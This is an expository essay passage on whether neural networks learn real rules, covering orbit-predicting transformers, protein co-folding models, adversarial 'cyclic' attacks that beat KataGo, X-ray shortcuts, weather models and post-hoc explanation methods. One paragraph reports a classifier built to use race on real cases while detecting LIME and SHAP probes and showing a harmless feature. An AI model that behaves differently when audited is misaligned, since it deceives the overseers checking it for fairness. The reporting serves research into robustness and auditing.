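In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. The first problem they found was with its tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins on an axis started with a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. When they tried to recover the coordinates from the learned lists, the best linear fit had an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

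A network with such a poor map can't accurately calculate distances, which it needs to calculate gravity. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) similarly argues that a generated video may break the laws of motion because the model got the state of the scene wrong, even if it has learned those laws.

The map was poor because the bins were too fine for the amount of data. In an experiment with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

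1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes each position less precise.

Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers avoided this trade-off. But because the network predicts a long orbit from its own earlier predictions, this let small errors grow until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With the right amount of noise, it beat the best token-based networks at every amount of data tested.

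But it still hadn't learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues looked inside for the force and for the quantities that describe an ellipse, such as its length and width. What they found depended on how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the R² of the best linear fit:

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

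With 100 positions the network worked like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the past and continuing along it. With two, it calculated forces.

Newton's law makes two positions enough. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r_next = 2r_now − r_previous + a Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity, which points towards the sun and has size GM/r² for a sun of mass M. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends it towards the sun. Nothing in the formula depends on older positions.

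This result shows that a transformer can learn Newtonian forces from orbits, which Vafa had not denied. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he explains that his team's question about foundation models was "have they done it so far?"

Liu and colleagues' results support the critics' main point. Training for accuracy did not lead to Newton's law, because networks given more positions predicted orbits better. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A team that chose its network by prediction error alone would have picked the one that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues call the two-position limit a minimal assumption, and it is much weaker than building in the law of gravity. But they chose it because they knew the form of Newton's equations, and scientists studying an unknown law wouldn't know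 which limit to impose.

Their test was also easier than Vafa's in some respects. Each simulation had a single planet, and every sun had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes find only quantities researchers already know to look for, and that the network doesn't output an equation.

Other successes with orbits depended on stronger assumptions. Vafa and colleagues cite a project that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network with his laws of motion built in. Freeborn trained two systems on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky. It reproduced the observations, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards, but it gave no orbit in space. Freeborn built the second system on Kepler's main idea, that planets follow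 ellipses around the Sun. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096 and the Martian year at 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and about 687 days.

A network can sometimes find a rule with much less help. Freeborn also trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. He used 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon answered those correctly but still got most of the others wrong. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100%, an effect researchers call grokking. Its scores also followed the pattern expected if they depended on the sum of the two numbers, as the rule requires.

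Nobody gave this network the rule, but the training method included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. Freeborn notes that without this penalty, such a network goes on memorising indefinitely. The task also has a very simple rule that a transformer can represent. Adding data and enlarging the network are less reliable ways to get it to learn the underlying rules. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system and found that greater scale helped under some conditions but did not make the networks consistently robust.

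### Drug molecules in ruined binding sites

Biologists have run a similar test on co-folding models, the networks they use to predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule, or ligand, that attaches to it. In one standard test, AlphaFold3 found the correct position for the ligand about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Drug designers need to know whether this accuracy comes from learning the physics of how atoms attract and repel each other.

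Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by disrupting the sites where ligands attach to proteins. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They made three versions of CDK2, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first version used glycine, which is tiny and removes most of the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

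With glycine, all four models still put ATP in the original site. With phenylalanine, two models left it entirely inside the blocked pocket and the other two moved it only partly away. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. With the contrasting amino acids, the models again put ATP in the original site.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the test with AlphaFold3 on 285 protein-ligand combinations. When the protein was unaltered, 78% of the high-confidence predictions had the ligand in the correct position. When the researchers altered the site, 42% to 52% still did, depending on the alteration.

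In physics-based simulations of CDK2, ATP was in the normal site 61% of the time and in the glycine version 42% of the time, so predicting that it would stay in the glycine version was not clearly wrong. The predictions for the other two versions were clearly wrong, because ATP was never in the site.

The models did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose, which gradually removes its ability to form the bonds that hold it in place, AlphaFold3 moved it out of the pocket little by little. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first addition. These results suggest that the models tend strongly to put ligands in familiar places but are somewhat sensitive to chemistry.

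The inputs again explain part of this. Most co-folding models use the results of searching databases for related proteins and known structures. Changing 11 amino acids usually leaves those results the same, so much of the input doesn't change. A model with different inputs might do better. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* also finds that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to the training data, as one would expect if the models mostly learn where known ligands attach.

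### Fractured understanding

Freeborn takes a position between the view that networks learn the rules of their domain and the view that they only imitate. He holds that a system understands something about its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and lets it predict new cases without relying on memory or luck. Such understanding comes in degrees, and both the Othello network and the network that learned to add have some.

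His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that networks often acquire real understanding, but in pieces. He expects the pieces to show in five ways:

- The quantities inside the network differ from the natural variables of the subject.
- Many local methods do the work of a few general principles.
- A small change to an input can carry it from one linear piece of the function to another, and the behaviour can change abruptly.
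- Some of the regularities hold only in the training data.
- The network mixes separate factors together, so engineers can't easily isolate or reuse them.

Freeborn thinks patchworks are common because large networks can fit the same data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find useful local patterns before a general principle. Once those patterns have made the loss small, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise, though in the addition task weight decay provided that pressure.

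The hypothesis fits the evidence from Othello and co-folding better than either extreme does. But it could also fit almost any mixture of successes and failures, especially since Freeborn allows that some networks do find unified rules. To fix this weakness, it needs to predict where and how a network will fail.

Orbits would make a good test, because Newton's law implies exact relations between different cases. Doubling every coordinate in the record of an orbit gives another possible orbit, around a star eight times as heavy, and the correct next position doubles as well. Rotating an orbit also gives another valid one. These changes fit Freeborn's proposal to check whether a network's predictions still hold after changes that should make no difference to the rule.

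Researchers could leave a range of orbit sizes and orientations out of the training data and then test the network on them. They would need to enter coordinates as numbers, because the network would fail on tokens it had never seen, whether or not it had learned the law. A network that had learned the law should stay accurate throughout the missing range. If it only extended patterns from similar orbits, its errors should grow steadily with distance from the training data. Freeborn's hypothesis predicts accurate stretches with abrupt failures between them, at boundaries that stay in the same place when researchers test new orbits.

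A network that fitted ellipses perfectly would also pass this test, so it takes another test to tell whether a network has learned Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces. The simulation could give a planet a sudden push, putting it on a new ellipse around the same star. A network that calculates forces needs only two positions after the push to continue correctly. One that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions should make errors until the positions from before the push drop out of its input. Liu and colleagues speculate that only networks that have learned the mechanism can handle cases very unlike their training data, and the push would test that directly.

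The most informative step would be to edit the network's internal state, as Li's team did with the Othello board. Researchers could fine-tune one network to predict positions, forces and orbital periods, then change its internal value for the planet's distance from the star. If the network uses a single model of the orbit for all three predictions, they should all change as Newton's law requires. If it uses a separate method for each, the edit might change the force correctly but leave the period unchanged.

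## Do unexplained systems fail where a rule would have held?

A network that has learned only parts of a rule can work well for years if the cases it gets wrong are rare. Critics expect it to fail suddenly when one of those cases comes up, even though a stated rule would have handled it correctly. A failure supports that claim only if a rule would have prevented it and nothing simpler, such as bad training data, explains it.

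### How a weak player beats KataGo

The critics' best evidence comes from Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

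In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs purely to beat the Go program KataGo. Like any player, these attackers could only place stones or pass, but they could also check how KataGo's network would respond to a position. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result. With this rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

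So they trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it learned what Go players now call the cyclic attack. A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played black. The attacker opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the attacker began a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, meaning it would eventually be captured. Elsewhere the attacker stayed near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

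KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small group. From move 74, the attacker slowly encircled that ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring, and therefore the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

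This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet a public Go server ranked the attacker at about beginner level, and a novice on the team beat it.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server. Pelrine even won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. People could write down the method as a rule, although nobody could write down how KataGo plays. The player lures the program into surrounding a small group, then surrounds the stones that surround it.

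To find what went wrong inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference left a gap in the ring but did not affect the best move or the safety of any group, yet the network evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one number for each point on the board) changed across the whole board. Those channels did not change when the researchers moved a stone in a ring that was already broken, so the error depends on the ring shape itself. The error may begin before layer 26, though, because versions of KataGo with and without training on such positions start to differ clearly around layer 21.

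It is less obvious which rule is missing. The rule of capture is the same for a ring as for any other group, and KataGo's search applies it exactly in every position it examines. But the search depends on the network to judge which groups are in danger, and no short rule does this for every position. KataGo lacks a general way of judging danger that also works for rings, which human beginners have even if they can't fully state it. The failure is strong evidence that KataGo's skill has gaps where human understanding does not, but weaker evidence that written rules would have filled them.

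### Training against the attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the protection held against newly trained attackers. They also built two defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer.

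| Version of KataGo | Defence | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More practice with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | More practice with rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version | Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Researchers' version | Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

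The win rates don't form a trend, because a different attacker played in each row. The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team, reports that the attacker in the third row won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

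The transformer was a test of one explanation for the weakness. KataGo's original network is convolutional, which means that each layer combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups. For example, a network that passed counts of liberties from stone to stone might count the same liberties twice when the stones form a ring. The transformer can compare distant points directly, but it also lost to the attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the training is the cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weakness, so neither side learns to exploit it.

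Even after this training, the networks still lost to attacks that slightly varied the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variations subtle and no harder to defend against. These losses are better evidence than the original defeat that the networks lack a general rule, because a shortage of examples no longer explains the failure as easily. Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe. The latest network they tested is from May 2024, so their results don't establish how well a 2026 version would defend against these attacks.

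They also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games this way at 512 visits. KataGo made this mistake even though it had practised under the rule and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids, so supplying a rule to a network does not ensure that the network will use it.

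### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In medicine, failures have more often begun with the data. A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a shortcut that became a standard warning. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

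At Mount Sinai, 34% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. A network could easily do this, because when the researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

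Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates at the two institutions while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more useful the shortcut was, the better the network did at the hospitals that supplied its training data. When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the gap between familiar and new hospitals almost disappeared. The researchers had not given the network any rule about lungs, so the gap came from the data. Still, a radiologist who saw the same lopsided collection would not diagnose pneumonia from a metal marker, because background knowledge, which the network lacked, protects people from some bad data.

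Many teams repeated the mistake in 2020, when they rushed to detect COVID-19 from X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. Swapping the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's image shifted the predictions accordingly, and had significantly more effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

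Two of their other results complicate the case against deep learning. A much simpler logistic regression, using features from a ready-made network, lost as much performance at new hospitals as the deep networks did. Tests at new hospitals can also miss shortcuts that work everywhere. For instance, networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in any hospital, so if more men than women in the records have the disease, a network can score well by using sex instead of the lungs. A readable model in the pneumonia project had learned a similar shortcut, the asthma rule. Readable systems can therefore learn shortcuts too, but opacity makes them harder to notice.

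Better data helped in some cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast in one popular COVID-19 collection, but not in three assembled by medical professionals. More data of the same kind may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

Newer models still show signs of the problem. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a general model that accepts images and text on separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts the model relied on most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. These show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 about an almost identical shortcut, in which a network detects a collapsed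 lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need it most.

However, a model may contain information about the hospital without using it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment on a foundation model for tissue slides in which a researcher filtered out most of the information that identified the hospital. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for recognising disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. If the model had relied mainly on the hospital to recognise disease, the second AUC should have dropped much further.

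### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test, because researchers can remove a kind of event from the training data and see whether a network can predict it after learning only from milder ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on FourCastNet, a network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and then uses each prediction to make the next. They removed every moment between 1979 and 2015 when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which eliminated nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full data and on data missing a random quarter that included none of the strong storms.

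The test covered 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour in a day. The two comparison versions predicted this about a day late. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then grow slowly into a moderate Category 3 storm. It made the same kind of mistake on the other cyclones, even when its forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data. But it predicted ordinary weather and the cyclones' paths about as well as the other versions, so the usual accuracy scores did not reveal this weakness.

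The network could transfer some of what it had learned between oceans. Copies trained on strong storms from other oceans, but none from the western Pacific, predicted that all 13 Pacific test storms would intensify. For 3 of them, the copies did about as well as the fully trained version.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a law of physics. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the inward push of air pressure in a cyclone approximately balances the forces that push the circling air outward:

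g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side gives the pressure force, where g is gravity and Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure. On the right, V is the speed of the wind around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this law whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The fully trained version still forecast the storms fairly well, so the researchers attribute the failure mainly to the missing examples.

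Breaking this particular law doesn't explain the difference between the versions, but the gap in the data did so much damage because the network had no physical equations to work from. A conventional forecasting program calculates the weather from such equations, so it can produce a Category 5 storm without a record of an earlier one. Like the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law, this one succeeded on familiar cases without the general rule.

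However, physics-based programs do not always forecast extremes better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two AI models with the European weather centre's physics-based system. Each produces a set of forecasts that should cover the likely outcomes. Of the heat records in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The figure for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 was 9% to 17%. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities for extremes.

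Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that AI models were worse at forecasting records. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to the type of model tested. A network trained on squared error to give a single forecast learns to predict the average outcome. If 30 and 40 degrees are equally likely, it predicts 35 and misses the record.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar advantage for cyclones. WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately.

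These results are consistent with the FourCastNet test, because neither comparison removed the strongest events from the training data, and a heat record in one town may be an ordinary temperature somewhere else. The results show that networks can beat explicit equations on rare events similar to those in their training data. The AI models still depend on the equations, though, because they start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system helps to construct.

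### Driverless cars and closed roads

Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026. But some of its cars drove into a section of freeway closed for construction.

Almost any driver can state the rule against entering a closed road, but the mistake alone doesn't show that the cars made it because they lacked that rule. They might have had the rule but failed to recognise the closure, or an outdated map might have shown the road as open. The rule helps only if the car can tell that a road is closed. Cones, signs and parked patrol cars can be arranged in many ways, and recognising them is a skill that people find hard to put into rules.

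A driverless car can make mistakes like this one, which a sober driver would not make, and still be much safer than human drivers on average, because people cause many injuries by speeding, drinking or looking at their phones. The company's low crash rate is good evidence about the average risk on the roads where its cars drove, but not about how they will respond to a kind of roadblock they have rarely encountered.

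### Systems with rules fail too

The rule about passing completely stopped the first attack on KataGo, which is very direct evidence that a missing rule caused that failure. But it did nothing against the cyclic attack, and it made KataGo play on in games that were clearly over, which annoyed its human opponents. Stated rules had limits in other systems too. MYCIN's rules were no help outside one small area of medicine, and the Boeing 737 MAX program was following its instructions exactly when it pushed the nose down.

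People can often find the limits of a stated rule by reading it. Anyone who reads the rule about passing can see that it doesn't cover rings. A network's limits are harder to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

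## Do explanations added after training reveal the rule?

A tool that recovered a network's rule after training would make weaknesses like KataGo's much easier to find. Post-hoc explanation methods are the most popular attempt to build one. They produce a readable explanation of a finished model's output without changing the model, so developers can keep their most accurate system. Rudin objected that these explanations only approximate the model. How much they can reveal depends on what the method computes.

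### Four ways to explain one output

The simplest method uses the same calculus as training. Gradient descent computes how fast the loss changes with each weight. A gradient explanation keeps the weights fixed and computes how fast one of the network's scores changes with each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to images to produce saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the largest gradients. *Saliency-driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes these as the pixels where the smallest change would affect the score most.

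Each image given to the digit reader lies in a region where the network reduces to f(x) = Ax + b. There, the gradient of the score for "seven" is exactly the row of A for that digit. Those 784 numbers are correct throughout the region, but they don't give the formula for the next one.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the ability to run the model. Suppose a classifier labels a message as being about Christianity or atheism. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with different words missing and records the classifier's answer for each. It then looks for a simple model g that minimises

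L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g reproduces the answers of the original model f, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original message, and Ω penalises complexity. In practice g is a weighted sum of a few words. The user sees those words, each with a number for how strongly it counted towards or against the answer. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

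SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings according to what each member adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it to divide a prediction among the input features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others take values drawn from the data. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

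φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the prediction when someone reveals feature i, taken over every order of revealing the features. The values always add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average output. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so software usually estimates the values from samples.

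A counterfactual explanation is another case that would have received a different decision. In an example from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a bank tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the method starts from the applicant's data x and finds the smallest change v that alters the decision:

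minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

Practical software usually searches near the original case and returns one that gets a different decision, though it may not be the closest such case. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand, contest and change decisions, and argued that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic.

### The same explanation for different rules

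A small example shows how much an explanation can leave out. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on whether they have a job (x₁) and whether they have savings (x₂), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of all applicants have a job, half have savings, and the two are independent. The model gives a score of 1 to anyone with both and 0 to everyone else.

For an applicant with both, the Shapley values work out as follows:

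1. Before anyone reveals either fact, the average score is 1/4, because one applicant in four has both.
2. Revealing the job first raises the average to 1/2, a gain of 1/4.
3. Revealing the job second, when the savings are already known, raises it from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2.
4. The average of the two gains is 3/8, and by symmetry the savings also get 3/8.

Suppose the lender instead uses the score −1/2 + 3/4(x₁ + x₂). The average score is again 1/4, and the applicant with both again gets 1. Revealing the job adds 3/8 whether it comes before or after savings, so the Shapley values are also the same. A third rule, which gives 1 to anyone with a job or savings and −2 to anyone with neither, also has Shapley values of 3/8 and 3/8.

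| Applicant | Both required | Weighted sum | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Job only | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Savings only | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Shapley values for the first applicant | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 | 3/8, 3/8 |

SHAP's arithmetic is right in every column, but an applicant who learns that her job and savings each contributed 3/8 can't tell whether she would still get the loan if she lost her job. If the lender approves scores of 1/2 or more, losing her job would get her rejected under the first two rules but not under the third.

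A counterfactual would answer her question, because under the third rule the decision changes only if she loses both. It couldn't distinguish between the first two rules, which approve the same people at that threshold.

### Manipulation and disagreement

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found more troubling failures when they replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps. The maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but some more elaborate methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps couldn't have shown what the network had learned, though they may have looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects.

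In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person's record. They built a classifier that used race to decide real cases but switched to a harmless feature when it detected an artificial one, so the explanations named the harmless feature. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) points out that a company screening job applicants controls both the model and the explanation method, and has a reason to make its explanations look fair.

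Explanations can also conflict when nobody is trying to deceive. A 2022 study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular methods often explain the same prediction differently. A LIME user, for example, has to choose how similar an altered copy must be to the original to count heavily, and a different choice can produce a different explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Those who scored the importance of features, as LIME and SHAP do, used 16 different techniques between them. Fifteen of the 34 said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

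In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that when the class of possible models is rich enough, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how a model would respond to a change in its input.

### When an explanation carries information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, proved a broader result that covers several kinds of explanation. They start from what a person already knows, which is that the model belongs to some class F of functions, such as all decision trees. Seeing its output for one case, x₀, rules out every function that gives a different output there. An explanation may then rule out more:

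F_predict = the functions in F with the same output at x₀

F_explain = the functions in F_predict that would also have the same explanation at x₀

If the two sets are identical, the explanation is trivial. For example, "the score is 0.8 because the model computes 0.8" is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing.

Ruling out a few odd functions isn't enough either, so Günther and colleagues require the remaining set to be less flexible. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity. Pick n cases at random, toss a coin for each to label it +1 or −1, and find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels:

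Rₙ(F) = average of [ the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) over all f in F ]

Here σᵢ is the label of case xᵢ, and the average is over many random cases and coin tosses. If a set contains a function to match any sequence of tosses, then knowing that the model is in the set gives no clue about its other outputs. An explanation is informative if it makes the set less flexible:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

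In the lender's case, the applicant's score of 1 leaves the scores of the three other kinds of applicant unknown. The Shapley values link those three scores so that choosing one fixes the other two. The explanation is therefore informative, even though it fits several rules. Someone who also knew that the score was a weighted sum could recover the rule exactly. Explanations lose their value when the set of possible functions is much larger:

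| Explanation | Carries no information if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The function's slope is limited and cannot change too fast |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Counterfactual (some case with a different decision) | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited |
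| Counterfactual (the closest such case) | – | Always, for the classes in the row above |

Adding the gradient does not reduce the set's flexibility. To prove this, we take the function with the right output at x₀ that best matches the coin tosses, and bend it within a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ until its slope at x₀ equals the model's. The neighbourhood can be small enough to contain none of the n random cases, so the bent function matches the tosses just as well.

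SHAP's failure is more surprising because it uses outputs from much more of the input space. It fails because the Shapley values at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep enough tree can give each random case its own tiny branch, which contains no cases that share a feature value with x₀ and barely affects the average. Even an additive model has this problem if its curves can be arbitrarily complicated, because SHAP reveals the height of each curve at only one point.

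LIME has no row in the table because Günther and colleagues analysed the exact gradient and treated LIME as an approximation to it.

A developer can restore information in two ways. One is to show that the model itself is simple or smooth, as in the table. The other is to guarantee that the explanation is locally stable, which means that for any two cases x and y within a distance r of x₀,

‖explanation(x) − explanation(y)‖ ≤ δ‖x − y‖

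for a stated δ. With this guarantee, gradients are informative for every differentiable function whose slope has some upper limit. The digit reader helps to show why. Its gradient is constant within a linear region, so someone who knows the gradient and how far the region extends can calculate every score inside it. The closest counterfactual is informative for a similar reason, since it implies that no case nearer to x₀ gets a different decision.

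One objection is that an explanation of a single decision was never meant to reveal the whole function. Günther and colleagues answer that explanation methods work by testing the model on other inputs. People's questions also concern other inputs. An applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and a doctor asks whether the prediction would change if the patient's blood pressure fell.

A more serious limit of the theorem, which its proponents acknowledge, is that it establishes whether an explanation carries any information, but not how much. A function's slope limit may be so high that its gradient is useless in practice, yet the gradient still counts as informative. Conversely, a trained network is not an arbitrary function, and its developers know a good deal about its design and training. SHAP values can therefore still be useful, but the theorem shows that their usefulness depends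 on knowledge about the model that SHAP does not provide.

*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) finds a different obstacle, which can come from the task itself. A sufficient explanation is a part of the input that guarantees the output whatever else the input contains. No such part exists for a case that is contained in another case with a different label. For example, the review "good" is positive, but "not good" contains it and is negative, so no part of "good" can guarantee a positive label. Under a weaker test, the chosen part only has to produce the same output with the rest of the input deleted. At least one explanation always passes this test, but for some tasks it reveals nothing about the classifier.

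### What the methods have helped people find

The best defence of post-hoc explanations is that they have exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier for Christianity and atheism on messages from online newsgroups, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

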